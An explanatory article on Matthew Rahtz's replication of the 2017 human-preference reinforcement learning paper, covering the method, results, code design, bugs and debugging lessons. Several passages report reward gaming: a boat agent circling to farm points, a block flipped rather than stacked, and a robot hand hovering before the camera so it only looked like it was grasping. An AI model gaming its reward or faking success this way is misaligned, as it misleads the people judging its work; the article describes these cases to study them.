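# Matthew Rahtz's replication of "Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences"

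## The method Rahtz set out to reproduce

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained computer agents to play games and control simulated robots from people's choices between pairs of short video clips. Matthew Rahtz later rebuilt the method as a side project. He reached his main goals, but according to his account, *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018), the project took about eight months instead of the planned three.

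The 2017 paper was a collaboration between two AI laboratories, OpenAI and DeepMind. Its method is an early form of what researchers now call reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert treats the paper as the primary reference for the period before language models in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT, and developers still use it as one stage of training language models, alongside newer methods that reward answers a computer can check.

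### Reinforcement learning and its rewards

Reinforcement learning (RL) means training an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. OpenAI's introductory RL course defines the basic terms in *Part 1*. At every step, the agent receives an observation of its environment, such as the pixels on a game screen, and takes an action, such as moving a paddle up. It also receives a reward, a number for how good the current state is. The policy is the rule that picks actions from observations. In "deep" RL, the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its weights so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

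Normally a programmer writes the reward, and it is easy to write one that doesn't capture what the programmer wants. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the route but none for progress round the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but still scored on average 20 percent more than human players. *Specification gaming* (2020), by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues including Rahtz, gives a robotics example. The designers wanted a red Lego block on top of a blue one and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, so the agent flipped the red block over instead of stacking it.

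A more careful programmer could repair both of these rewards. But Christiano and colleagues argue that for a task such as scrambling an egg, it is unclear how to write a suitable reward at all. One alternative is to learn from demonstrations, but this fails when a person cannot demonstrate the behaviour, as with a robot that has many joints and a very non-human body. Another is to have a person score everything the agent does, but deep RL needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for people to watch. So the 2017 method uses a small number of human judgments to train a second neural network, the reward predictor, which then supplies the reward for the rest of the agent's experience. Earlier researchers had tried the same idea on much smaller problems, often with features written by hand. The 2017 paper's contribution was to make it work with deep RL.

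### How the training loop works

The policy acts in its environment, producing a long record of observations and actions. An ordinary RL algorithm updates the policy as it acts, but the reward at each step comes from the reward predictor, and the agent never receives the true score.

The program cuts clips of one to two seconds from this record. In the paper's tests on Atari video games, a clip lasted 25 steps, or about 1.7 seconds. A person sees two clips and answers that the left is better, the right is better, they are equally good, or it is impossible to tell. The program discards "impossible to tell" answers and stores the others.

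The reward predictor then trains on the stored comparisons by supervised learning, in which a network adjusts its weights until its predictions fit known answers. The updated weights go back to the part of the program that trains the policy, which continues training with a slightly different reward.

All three processes run at the same time. The policy keeps playing while the person is still deciding, and the predictor keeps training on the answers received so far, so the policy has to learn from a reward that keeps changing. Christiano and colleagues chose A2C (advantage actor-critic) for the Atari games and TRPO (trust region policy optimisation) for the simulated robots because they expected these RL algorithms to cope with the changing reward. A2C, which Rahtz also used, runs several copies of the game in parallel (16 in the paper) and updates the policy every few steps. It also learns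 to estimate how much reward to expect, and makes actions more likely when they turn out better than the estimate.

The researchers asked for comparisons because people gave them more consistently than absolute scores. They used clips instead of single frames because a person needs a moment to understand any scene, and a longer clip provides more information for that time. Very long clips give the predictor less information per frame, so the researchers looked for the shortest clip length at which judging time began to increase linearly with length.

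### From choices to a reward

The reward predictor gives a number to each moment of behaviour, but the person judges only whole clips. A formula connects the two. Write $R_1$ for the sum of the predicted rewards over clip 1, and $R_2$ for the same sum over clip 2. The predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. It works like Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

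Training looks for the predictor that makes the recorded answers as probable as possible. It does so by minimising the cross-entropy loss, summed over all stored comparisons:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum \left[\mu_1 \log P(1 \succ 2) + \mu_2 \log P(2 \succ 1)\right]$$

Here $\mu_1$ is 1 and $\mu_2$ is 0 if the person chose clip 1. The values swap if the person chose clip 2, and both are 0.5 for a tie.

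Suppose the predicted rewards add up to 1 for clip 1 and 0 for clip 2. Then $P(1 \succ 2)$ is 2.718 / (2.718 + 1), or about 0.73. If the person chose clip 1, this comparison adds −log 0.73, about 0.31, to the loss. If the person chose clip 2, it adds −log 0.27, about 1.31, and training adjusts the predictor more strongly, raising its rewards for what happens in clip 2 and lowering them for what happens in clip 1. A tie adds 0.81. Over many comparisons, the same kinds of moment turn up in preferred and rejected clips, so the predictor can learn which moments matter even though nobody labels individual moments.

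Adding 10 to both sums leaves the probability at 0.73, because only the difference between them matters. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) make the general point in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of how the same formula is used for language models, that comparisons can identify differences in reward but never its absolute level. Doubling every reward does change the probability, from 0.73 to 0.88, but it doesn't change the ranking of the clips, and Christiano and colleagues treat the scale as arbitrary too. An RL algorithm is sensitive to both level and scale, so the program normalises the predicted rewards, shifting and rescaling them to a fixed mean and spread, before the policy trains on them. A mistake at this step can be hard to notice because the predictor's accuracy on comparisons can still look fine.

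### Additions to the basic method

The full system has several more parts. These are the ones that matter for Rahtz's version and for later implementations:

- Christiano and colleagues trained an ensemble of three reward predictors. Each one trained on its own random sample of the comparisons, drawn with replacement, so that some comparisons appeared twice and others not at all. The program normalised each predictor's output separately and averaged the three.
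- The ensemble also chose what to ask. The program drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed, had each predictor forecast the person's answer, and showed the person the pairs on which the forecasts varied most.
- To prevent overfitting, where a network memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones, the researchers used L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights. They held back a share of the comparisons (1/e, about 37 percent) as a validation set and adjusted the penalty during training to keep the loss on that set between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. The Atari predictor also used batch normalisation, which rescales values inside the network, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training.
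- The formula assumed a 10 percent chance that the person answers at random. People make slips even when one clip is obviously better, and the basic formula treats such a slip as nearly impossible. With a gap of 10 between the two sums, a wrong answer would add about 10 to the loss. Under the 10 percent assumption no answer has a probability below 0.05, and the same slip adds about 3.
- The rate of questions fell over time. On Atari it was roughly proportional to 5 million / (T + 5 million) after T frames of play, which halves the rate after 5 million frames and cuts it to a tenth after 45 million.
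- Before any RL on Atari, the program collected 500 comparisons of clips from an untrained policy and trained the predictor on them for 200 epochs, or passes through the data. Otherwise the policy might learn something bad from an untrained predictor and never recover.
- On Atari the program normalised the predicted reward to a standard deviation of 0.05. On the robotics tasks the figure was 1. The small value let the researchers keep the A2C settings that already worked with the games' real rewards.

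They also removed clues to the goal from the environment. They blacked out the score on the Atari screen and hid from the agent when it lost a life or the game ended, since the agent could infer that dying matters if the game stopped whenever it died. On the robotics tasks, where an episode would normally end when the robot fell over, they replaced the ending with a penalty.

### The results in 2017

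The first experiments used tasks with a known score, which the researchers hid from the agent and used to measure how well it had learned. They compared learning from human choices with learning from synthetic preferences, which the program generates from the true score, and with ordinary RL on that score.

On eight simulated robotics tasks, such as making a one-legged hopper or a four-legged "ant" move forward, agents trained on 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained with ordinary RL. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, except on the ant task, where they did clearly better, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer an upright robot. With 1,400 synthetic comparisons, agents did slightly better than with the true reward, possibly because the predictor gives some credit for behaviour that usually leads to reward,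 so the agent gets useful signals earlier. In the conference version, Christiano and colleagues add that small differences in reward scale, or in a setting that encourages exploration, may also be responsible.

The seven Atari games were harder, and the researchers used 5,500 human comparisons for them. In Pong and the shooting game BeamRider, 3,300 synthetic comparisons were enough to match or come close to ordinary RL. In Seaquest and Qbert, synthetic preferences got near that level more slowly, and in Space Invaders and Breakout they never reached it, though the agents did improve. Human comparisons mostly did as well as the same number of synthetic ones, or slightly worse. With human comparisons, the agent never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. But in Enduro, a driving game about overtaking, the agent trained on human comparisons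 beat ordinary RL with A3C, the asynchronous form of A2C. An agent acting at random rarely passes a car and so rarely earns any reward, whereas people rewarded any progress towards passing one. In DeepMind's announcement of the work, *Learning through human feedback*, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) describe the failures more harshly than the paper does, writing that in a couple of games like Qbert and Breakout the system "failed to work at all".

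Each experiment needed only half an hour to five hours of human time, because contractors took three to five seconds on an average comparison. The researchers estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 for computing and about $36 for 5,000 human answers at the US minimum wage.

In other experiments, the researchers themselves gave feedback to teach behaviours for which no score existed. The hopper learned to do backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons in under an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the policy gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience in that time. The team also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, but it produced a less elegant flip. In Enduro, about 1,300 comparisons and 4 million frames of play taught the agent to stay level with other cars instead of passing them, although changes in the background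 confused it. Rahtz later reproduced the Enduro behaviour, but none of the others that lacked a score.

The method can also fail because the predictor learns what looks good to the person watching. A simulated robot hand meant to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping. OpenAI dealt with this case by adding thick lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

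The number of runs behind these results matters for a replication, because two runs of the same program can end very differently if they start from different random seeds, the numbers that fix a run's random choices. The curves for synthetic preferences and ordinary RL average five runs on the robotics tasks and three on Atari, but each curve for human feedback shows a single run. A good or bad result on one game with human feedback could therefore owe a lot to luck or to the particular contractors. The paper attributes the uneven progress on the hopper task to one contractor who departed from the usual schedule. It also reports that on the robotics tasks, training on a learned reward "tends to be less stable and higher variance" than training on the true one, with a comparable average, but it does not examine this further.

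### Which parts mattered

Christiano and colleagues also ran ablations, which remove one part of a system at a time to see what it contributes. These used only synthetic preferences, with 700 comparisons on the robotics tasks and 5,500 or slightly fewer on Atari.

Collecting all the comparisons at the start caused the most striking failure. In Pong this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, which led to endless rallies. Leike and colleagues explain that as the agent improves, it reaches situations no one has judged, and where the predictor overestimates their reward, the agent learns to seek them out. Fresh comparisons during training correct these overestimates. On the robotics tasks, comparing single frames instead of clips also hurt performance, and the researchers would have needed many more comparisons to make up the difference.

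Choosing questions by disagreement made performance worse on some tasks than picking pairs at random, even though it should save human effort, since an answer that all three predictors already agree on teaches them little. "Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences" calls its measure of uncertainty "a crude approximation". The ablation that kept only one predictor also had to pick its pairs at random, because measuring disagreement takes more than one predictor. The fair way to judge the ensemble's effect is therefore to compare that ablation with the version that kept the ensemble and picked at random.

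## What the replication reproduced, left out and cost

Rahtz's replication had three milestones, and he published run times for each along with his code:

- A dot learns to move to the centre of a square. Rahtz invented this task as an easy first test and used synthetic preferences for it. Training takes 150,000 steps, or about an hour on a machine with a GPU, a graphics chip that speeds up neural-network training.
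- An agent learns to play Pong, also from synthetic preferences. This takes 20 million steps, or about 13 hours on a 16-core machine without a GPU.
- An agent learns to stay alongside other cars in Enduro, this time from human preferences. This takes about two and a half hours on an 8-core machine with a GPU.

In the Enduro run, a person spends about an hour judging 500 pairs of clips from an untrained policy. The reward predictor trains on those answers for half an hour, and then the policy trains for an hour while the person keeps judging pairs. Reusing saved answers and shortening the first round of predictor training cuts the run to about half an hour. Rahtz's pace of 500 answers an hour is about seven seconds per pair, slower than the three to five seconds the contractors took in 2017. If that pace held throughout, a full run used around 1,000 comparisons, compared with roughly 1,300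 in the original.

### How much of the original this covers

The 2017 paper reported on eight robotics tasks, seven Atari games and three behaviours that had no score. Rahtz covered two of the Atari games, one of them only for its unscored behaviour, and added the dot task. He attempted no robotics, which ruled out the other two unscored behaviours, the backflip and a simulated "half-cheetah" that moved forward on one leg after 800 comparisons. Christiano and colleagues had used a different RL algorithm and a much smaller reward predictor for the robotics tasks, so Rahtz would have had to build and debug a good deal more to include them.

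Rahtz could also have chosen harder games than Pong and Enduro. In 2017, synthetic preferences had matched or nearly matched ordinary RL on Pong but had fallen short on Breakout and Space Invaders. In Enduro, changes in the background had confused the original agent. Rahtz put a time limit on the game so that the weather never changed, which made his version easier than the paper's.

Rahtz published example training curves and a video, but no table of scores averaged over many random seeds. The replication succeeded in a limited sense. Working outside the two laboratories, he built the whole training loop from the published description and got the intended behaviour on three tasks, one of them with real human answers and no score available. He based his A2C code on Baselines, OpenAI's public collection of RL algorithms. He did not measure how many comparisons it takes to match ordinary RL,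 or whether human answers work as well as synthetic ones on the same game, so he left the paper's claims on both points unchecked.

Rahtz questioned whether the Enduro result shows that a deep network can generalise from a few judgments to new situations. By the end of a run, the person has judged clips covering nearly every position a car can take on the track, so the predictor might have memorised which positions the person liked. He suggested testing this with a much simpler predictor that ranks the clips and gives each new moment the reward of the most similar clip.

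More encouragingly, the reward predictor in Pong seemed to give a small positive reward whenever the agent hit the ball, although the game gives points only when a player misses. This fits Christiano and colleagues' suggestion that a learned reward gives credit earlier. Rahtz saw this on a graph of predicted rewards and did not measure its effect on training.

### How the code is organised

Rahtz wrote the training loop's three processes as separate parts of the program: the A2C workers play the game and train the policy, the preference interface collects the answers, and a third process trains the reward predictor.

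The user sees two clips in one window and types L for left, R for right or E for equal, or presses Enter if the clips are impossible to compare. A smaller window plays the agent's last full episode to show how its behaviour is changing overall. The program needs no windows when the preferences are synthetic.

The workers send clips to the interface through a queue, which holds items from one process until another collects them. A person answers far more slowly than the agent plays, and the workers must never stop to wait, so they add a clip only when the queue is empty and discard the rest. This does no harm because clips are easy to produce. Between questions, the interface spends half a second collecting whatever clips it can, stores them in its own database and draws the next pair from there.

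A second queue carries human answers to the predictor. Rahtz designed this queue, unlike the first, to keep every item, because answers take human time to produce. If the queue is full, the interface waits until there is room. At the other end, a background thread constantly takes answers off the queue and stores them for training.

The workers also need the predictor's weights to compute rewards, so their process and the training process each keep a copy of the network. Rahtz used Distributed TensorFlow, a feature of Google's machine-learning library, to copy every update from the training process to the workers automatically. The workers' process then normalises the predicted rewards before the policy trains on them.

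This design lets a user run the stages separately, for example by collecting the first 500 answers one day and training on them later. It also makes the reward depend on three processes running at different speeds, so a fault in one can show up as bad behaviour in another.

In spring 2020 Cody Wild reworked Rahtz's code for the Center for Human-Compatible AI at UC Berkeley. The Berkeley version puts the preference system in a wrapper around the game, and the wrapper can pass on either the true reward or the predicted one. This lets researchers use the method with other RL algorithms and other environments that supply images. The original had one algorithm and three tasks built in.

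### Four simplifications

Rahtz reached his milestones without several features of the original system. He did not test each omission separately, so his results show that the method can work on these three tasks without those features, but not that the features are useless on harder tasks.

His predictor used dropout as its only protection against overfitting. He wrote code for batch normalisation but left it turned off, and he did not implement the original's self-adjusting L2 penalty. His program set aside validation data, so a user could see overfitting, but without that penalty the program would not correct it. Christiano and colleagues had also tested a version with dropout and no L2 penalty in their ablations.

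He also asked for comparisons at a constant rate, whereas the original gradually reduced the rate. The reduction was meant to produce a good predictor early while saving some comparisons for the new situations that a better agent reaches. Pong and the dot task use synthetic preferences, so a constant rate wastes no human effort there. In the Enduro run, the person answers for only about two hours, and their speed limits the rate anyway. The difference would matter more in a long training run with paid contractors.

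The third change was to use a single reward predictor and pick clips at random. Rahtz wrote code for an ensemble, but his early experiments suggested that training was more likely to succeed with random pairs than with the pairs on which the predictors disagreed most. He gave no figures for this, but it agrees with some of the 2017 ablations, and Ibarz, Leike and colleagues made the same choice in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018). Rahtz offered two possible explanations. Asking about the most uncertain clips may produce too many questions about strange situations and too few about common ones. Or asking about uncertain clips may be sound, but the ensemble's disagreement may be a poor measure of uncertainty, in which case another measure, such as one based on dropout, might do better.

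Finally, Rahtz left out the assumption that a person answers at random 10 percent of the time. He used the basic softmax formula for the probability of a choice. He wrote that he could not see a way to implement the 10 percent rule "that would actually affect the gradients", and later pointed to an entry in the project's issue tracker. The Berkeley version kept the basic formula.

### What the 10 percent rule does to the gradient

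The rule does change the gradients. Ibarz and colleagues, whose paper shares three authors with the 2017 one and uses almost the same predictor, print it explicitly. Where the basic method puts the predicted probability $P$ into the loss, they put

$$P_e = 0.9P + 0.05$$

The 0.05 is half of the 10 percent, because a random answer is equally likely to favour either clip.

Let $P$ be the probability that the predictor gave to the answer the person actually chose, and let $d$ be the total predicted reward of the chosen clip minus that of the rejected one. The gradient of the loss with respect to $d$ determines how hard training pushes the two totals apart. Since $P = 1/(1+e^{-d})$, a small change in $d$ changes $P$ at the rate $P(1-P)$. For the basic loss, $-\log P$, the size of the gradient is

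$$\frac{P(1-P)}{P} = 1-P$$

With the rule, the loss is $-\log(0.9P + 0.05)$ and the size becomes

$$\frac{0.9\,P(1-P)}{0.9P+0.05}$$

Differentiating removes the constant 0.05 from the top of the fraction. It stays on the bottom because the program adds it before taking the logarithm. The two versions compare as follows:

| Probability the predictor gave to the person's answer | Gradient, basic formula | Gradient, 10 percent rule |
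|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

The rule makes little difference when the predictor gives the person's answer a high probability or one near 0.5. When that probability is very low, the basic formula produces a gradient close to its maximum, while the rule shrinks the gradient as the probability falls. At $P = 0.01$, the gradient is 0.99 with the basic formula and about 0.15 with the rule.

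This figure arises because the second gradient equals the first multiplied by $0.9P/(0.9P+0.05)$, the probability that the person was answering properly, given the answer they gave. At $P = 0.01$ that probability is about 15 percent. In effect, a very surprising answer counts as probably a slip and changes the predictor little. The drawback is that a predictor that is confidently wrong also learns slowly from correct answers, and it takes several of them to change it much.

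The omission probably mattered little for two of Rahtz's three milestones, because they used synthetic preferences, which contain no slips. The Enduro run used human answers, so a careless keypress could have its full effect on the predictor. Ibarz and colleagues found that their human annotators made mistakes in 5 to 10 percent of comparisons. In their tests with errors added to synthetic answers, rates in that range did little damage in most games but a great deal in Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare. Their predictor already included the rule, so these tests don't show how well the basic formula would have handled errors.

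### Time and money

Rahtz estimated that the project would take three months, which he meant to be pessimistic, but it took about eight. According to *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, this was partly because he underestimated the hours each stage would need, but a large share of the delay came from other things coming up in his life. The eight months are therefore a poor measure of how hard the method is to reproduce. His record of working hours is more useful, and shows that getting the system to work on a supposedly simple environment took four times as long as writing the first implementation.

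He ran the experiments on his university's computing cluster and on two commercial services, Google Compute Engine and FloydHub, a company that rented out machines already set up for machine learning. He paid for cloud machines when the cluster was busy or when he needed a GPU, which the cluster didn't have.

| Provider | GPU time | CPU time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Compute Engine | 150 hours | 7,700 core-hours | $650 |
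| FloydHub | 292 hours | none listed | $200 |
| University cluster | none | 1,500 hours on 4 to 16 cores | not in the bill |

Rahtz's figure for CPU time on Compute Engine is the running time multiplied by the number of cores, but his figure for the university's cluster is the running time alone. The cluster time converts to between 6,000 and 24,000 core-hours, so he may have used more CPU time there than on Compute Engine. Someone without access to a cluster would have had to pay more than Rahtz's total of about $850 or do fewer runs.

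Rahtz blamed part of the bill on his early habit of launching runs before thinking a problem through, and part on the slowness of RL, which needs many hours of play to learn even Pong. Much of the rest came from having to repeat runs with different random seeds.

The only figure in the 2017 paper to compare with Rahtz's $850 is the $25 of computing for an Atari run, which Christiano and colleagues based on renting a machine with 16 CPUs and one GPU for about a day. Rahtz's $850 would have paid for 34 such runs, but it includes months of failed runs and debugging, while the $25 covers one run of a finished program. The 2017 team must have had failed runs too, but the paper doesn't report what the team spent on developing the method.

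## Why training kept failing, and the lessons Rahtz drew

When Rahtz finished his basic implementation, the program ran but the agents didn't learn. It took him a couple of months to find out why. In *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, he compares this to being stuck on a maths problem. With an ordinary bug, he could usually follow the evidence and make progress within a couple of days, but here he could only keep trying things until he found a useful clue.

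### Two normalisation errors

Training kept failing because of two normalisation mistakes. Rahtz normalised the game's frames for the policy network but forgot to do so for the reward predictor, which also takes them as input. He also made a mistake in normalising the predicted rewards used to train the policy.

An improvement he couldn't explain led Rahtz to the missing pixel normalisation. When he used the difference between successive frames as input, the system worked much better. He was tempted to keep the change and move on, but he didn't see why it should matter so much in such a simple environment. He eventually realised that subtracting one frame from another sets the unchanging background to zero. Normalisation can have much the same effect by subtracting each pixel's average value, so the improvement suggested that normalisation was missing somewhere. *Pong from pixels without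 reading Pong from Pixels*, a student's account of building a Pong agent from scratch, describes a similar step, in which the student shifted the pixel values so that the background was 0 and had less influence on the network's output.

Rahtz found the reward error by looking closely at the predicted rewards, which he was slow to think of doing. He doesn't describe the exact mistake, but a footnote warns that a running variance is tricky to calculate. The program needs an estimate of the rewards' spread during training, so it has to update that estimate as new rewards arrive. If the estimate is ten times too large, the policy receives rewards that are ten times too small.

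### Why the predictor's accuracy looked fine

Rahtz's reward predictor did well all along on the most obvious check, accuracy, which is the share of comparisons in which the predictor gives the preferred clip the higher total reward. An example with invented numbers, not a reconstruction of his bug, shows how that can happen. Suppose the predicted rewards for two 25-step clips add up to 2.0 for clip 1 and 1.5 for clip 2, and the person prefers clip 1.

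| Change to the predicted rewards | Clip sums | Predicted chance that clip 1 wins | Higher-ranked clip | Average reward per step in clip 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 and 1.5 | 0.62 | Clip 1 | 0.08 |
| Add 0.1 to every step | 4.5 and 4.0 | 0.62 | Clip 1 | 0.18 |
| Multiply by 10 | 20 and 15 | 0.99 | Clip 1 | 0.8 |
| Divide by 10 | 0.2 and 0.15 | 0.51 | Clip 1 | 0.008 |

The clips are equally long, so adding 0.1 to every step adds 2.5 to both sums and the probability stays at 0.62. Multiplying or dividing changes the probability but not the ranking, so accuracy is the same in all four rows.

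The policy, however, trains on the rewards themselves. Christiano and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99 on Atari, so each step further into the future counts for 1 percent less. An extra reward of 0.1 per step adds up to 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10 over the long run. Until A2C's estimate of future reward has risen by 10, almost any action seems to turn out better than expected, so training reinforces whatever the agent happened to do. If the agent can end the game by dying, a constant bonus also rewards it for merely surviving, and a constant penalty rewards it for dying quickly.

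The scale of the rewards matters because A2C also gives the policy a small bonus for keeping its actions varied. If the rewards are ten times too small, this bonus can outweigh them and the agent keeps acting almost at random. If they are ten times too large, the bonus has little effect and the policy may settle on a poor strategy before it has tried many others. Ibarz and colleagues, who renormalised their predicted rewards every 100,000 steps, describe deep RL as "very sensitive to the reward scale".

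Rahtz could not have caught the reward error by watching the predictor's loss either, because his program computes both the accuracy and the loss from the predictor's raw output and normalises that output only when passing it to the policy. imitation, a later open-source library for reward learning, can work the same way. Its *Reward Networks* documentation page describes a wrapper that standardises a reward network's predictions with a running mean and variance. The wrapper processes predictions for the policy and is not used to train the network. With this arrangement, a programmer has to inspect the normalised rewards to see a mistake in them.

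The missing pixel normalisation affected the reward predictor's input, but the predictor's accuracy still looked fine. Accuracy measures only whether the predictor ranks clips correctly by total reward. The policy trains on the reward at each step, and a predictor can rank clips correctly while assigning reward to the wrong steps.

Razin, Wang and colleagues describe a related problem in language models in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025). They prove that even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy extremely slowly if it gives nearly the same reward to all the answers the policy is likely to produce. The time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as one over the cube root of the variance in those rewards, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes the minimum time ten times longer. Normalisation would not necessarily help, because a model's rewards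 can vary widely overall and still be nearly equal for the answers a particular policy gives. This fault differs from Rahtz's, but the proof supports the same conclusion, that accuracy alone is not a sufficient check on a reward model.

### Dropout and a falling frame rate

Rahtz found another mistake while tidying the code at the end of the project. To compare two clips, the program runs each through its own copy of the reward predictor, with the same weights in both copies. Rahtz had let dropout switch off different parts of the two copies, so the same clip could get a different reward depending on which side of the screen it was on.

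He corrected this so that both copies dropped the same parts, and training stopped working completely, although the predictor's accuracy looked the same as before.

Rahtz didn't explain why. The mistake may have protected the predictor better against overfitting, because less of the noise cancels out in the difference between the two sums when the copies drop different parts than when they drop the same ones. Or he may have chosen his other settings while the mistake was in place, so they suited the faulty version. He warned that batch normalisation needs the same care in networks with shared weights, because the two copies must also use the same averages.

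For several months, Rahtz missed a multithreading bug, a fault in how parts of the program ran at the same time. The only symptom he mentions is a slight fall in frames processed per second as a run went on, which he saw but ignored. He later advised treating any odd measurement as a sign of something important, even when inefficient code would be an easy explanation.

### One success in three reruns

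Near the end of the project, when he thought everything basically worked, Rahtz started writing end-to-end tests, which train the whole system from scratch and check that the agent learns. He had trouble getting one to pass even on the dot task, his simplest environment. FloydHub had saved the code and the exact command for every job, so he reran the one that had originally worked. Only one of the three new runs succeeded.

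This revealed a serious problem but gave only a rough idea of its size. The 95 percent confidence interval for one success in three runs is about 1 to 91 percent. If the settings worked 91 percent of the time, three runs would produce at most one success only 2 or 3 percent of the time, and if they worked 1 percent of the time, at least one success would be about as unlikely. The original success can't count as a fourth run, because Rahtz chose that job because it had worked. Ten successes in 30 runs would have narrowed the interval to 17 to 53 percent.

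If the true success rate was one in three, a programmer who makes a correct fix and tests it with one run will see it fail two times out of three. Three runs will all fail 30 percent of the time, and it takes eight to have a 95 percent chance of at least one success. Rahtz discovered the instability only in the final stages, so he had judged most of his earlier changes without allowing for it. His conclusion that the dropout correction broke training is uncertain for the same reason, since he doesn't say how many runs he tried.

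Rahtz used Pong to show what repeated runs cost. Training took about 10 hours with 16 workers, or 160 CPU-hours, so three seeds needed 480 CPU-hours. FloydHub charged about $0.50 an hour for an 8-core machine, so he put the price at $5 a run and $15 for three seeds. But three 10-hour runs on 8 cores provide only 240 CPU-hours, so the price is $30 if each worker needs its own core. Either amount is small for a single test, but he had to pay it for every idea he wanted to check.

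### Thinking more and running less

Rahtz was used to programming with feedback in seconds or minutes. When a test is that quick, it makes more sense to check the first guess than to spend 15 minutes considering every possible cause. He carried this habit into a project where a run took 10 hours. He would guess at a cause, start a run, find the next morning that it had failed, and guess again. A week could pass this way without progress. Running several guesses in parallel cost more money, and he still didn't know what evidence he needed.

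His productivity improved when he began to spend half an hour or more listing possible causes and judging how well each fitted everything he had seen. He then chose the run that would best distinguish between them. This was hard in a side project. He had only an hour to work each day and each run lasted until the next day, so he felt pressure to start one before the hour was up. Eventually he was willing to spend several days thinking without starting a run.

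This way of working required better notes, because he sometimes had to connect results that were days or weeks apart. He settled on a log with four parts:

- the specific output he was working on
- his thoughts, including possible causes of the current problem and what to do next
- the runs in progress, each with the question it was meant to answer
- the results of finished runs, grouped by environment

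By the end, Rahtz was writing down almost everything he thought about the project. This took a lot of time, but he believed it was worth it and that it improved his thinking.

Before launching a run, he also asked himself how surprised he would be if it failed. If the answer was "not very", he imagined that it had failed, asked what had probably gone wrong, fixed that and asked himself the question again, until a failure would really surprise him. Five minutes of this could prevent a wasted 10-hour run, but he adopted the practice only towards the end and had no measurements of how much it helped.

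Late in the project, Rahtz also started recording as many measurements as possible during each run, such as how fast the queues moved and how long each batch took. He found that policy entropy, which measures how random the agent's choices are, was a much more sensitive sign of progress than the score per episode. He admitted that hindsight made it easy to say which measurements he should have started with.

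Joshua Achiam of OpenAI suggests a different way to deal with slow feedback. In *Spinning Up as a Deep RL Researcher* (2018), he advises beginners to debug on tasks so simple that a run takes less than five minutes, and to move to Atari only once the code works on those tasks. He agrees with Rahtz that RL is hard to debug, writing that broken RL code "almost always fails silently". He traces most such failures to a wrong equation or to data going to the wrong place, which fits Rahtz's unnormalised frames. He also recommends running every experiment with at least three seeds, and ten or more to be thorough.

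Rahtz's earlier habit of testing each guess would have suited five-minute runs, but even the dot task took about an hour from start to finish. He could have got closer to Achiam's limit by testing parts of the system separately, for example by training the policy on the true reward or the predictor on saved comparisons. But some faults appear only when the parts run together. Achiam also warns that code with a serious bug can still work in one environment, so a quick success on an easy task is weak evidence that the code is correct.

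Achiam and Rahtz give different advice on whether to write RL algorithms oneself, but they can both be right because they have different kinds of program in mind. Achiam tells beginners to implement as many of the main algorithms as they can, because this is the best way to understand them. Achiam means short programs with a single algorithm, often only 250 to 300 lines long. Rahtz advises against writing the algorithm oneself when it is only one component of a larger system, because if training fails, the programmer can't tell whether the algorithm or the rest of the system is at fault.

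For the same reason, Rahtz advised choosing papers with few interacting parts and checking that an existing algorithm can learn the task before adding anything else. He was especially wary of environments designed from scratch to be easy. Their rewards may not contain enough information to solve the task, or may depend on the agent's current action, so that a predictor given only the frames can't learn them. Ready-made environments can cause problems too. In some versions of the Atari games in OpenAI's Gym library, the agent's previous action is repeated a quarter of the time in place of the one it just chose.

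He recommended writing end-to-end tests as soon as the system seems to work. In his project, an earlier test with several seeds would have exposed the instability before he judged months of changes by single runs.

### Engineering skill and research skill

Rahtz had taken on the project to become a better researcher, but he concluded that it had mostly made him a better engineer. He had learned to recognise common RL mistakes, work more efficiently and design programs whose parts run at different speeds. He didn't feel much better at research, where he thought the harder task was finding ideas that are interesting and concrete enough to work on. That takes wide knowledge of concepts and good "taste" in choosing between them. He suggested that reading influential papers and writing critical summaries might have taught him more. For someone who wants both kinds of skill, he recommended extending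 a paper that comes with clean code.

Rahtz published the post on 6 April 2018, and people learning deep RL soon began to use it. Achiam's guide, published that October, listed it among its references. One student read both essays before starting the project described in *Pong from pixels without reading Pong from Pixels*. The student called them very useful, but still found it hard to tell bugs from bad settings. An eight-hour run with a discount factor of 0.99 did no better than random play, while a run with 0.999 produced an agent that could often return the ball. The student credited the new setting, but apparently ran each setting only once, so a lucky seed could also explain the difference.

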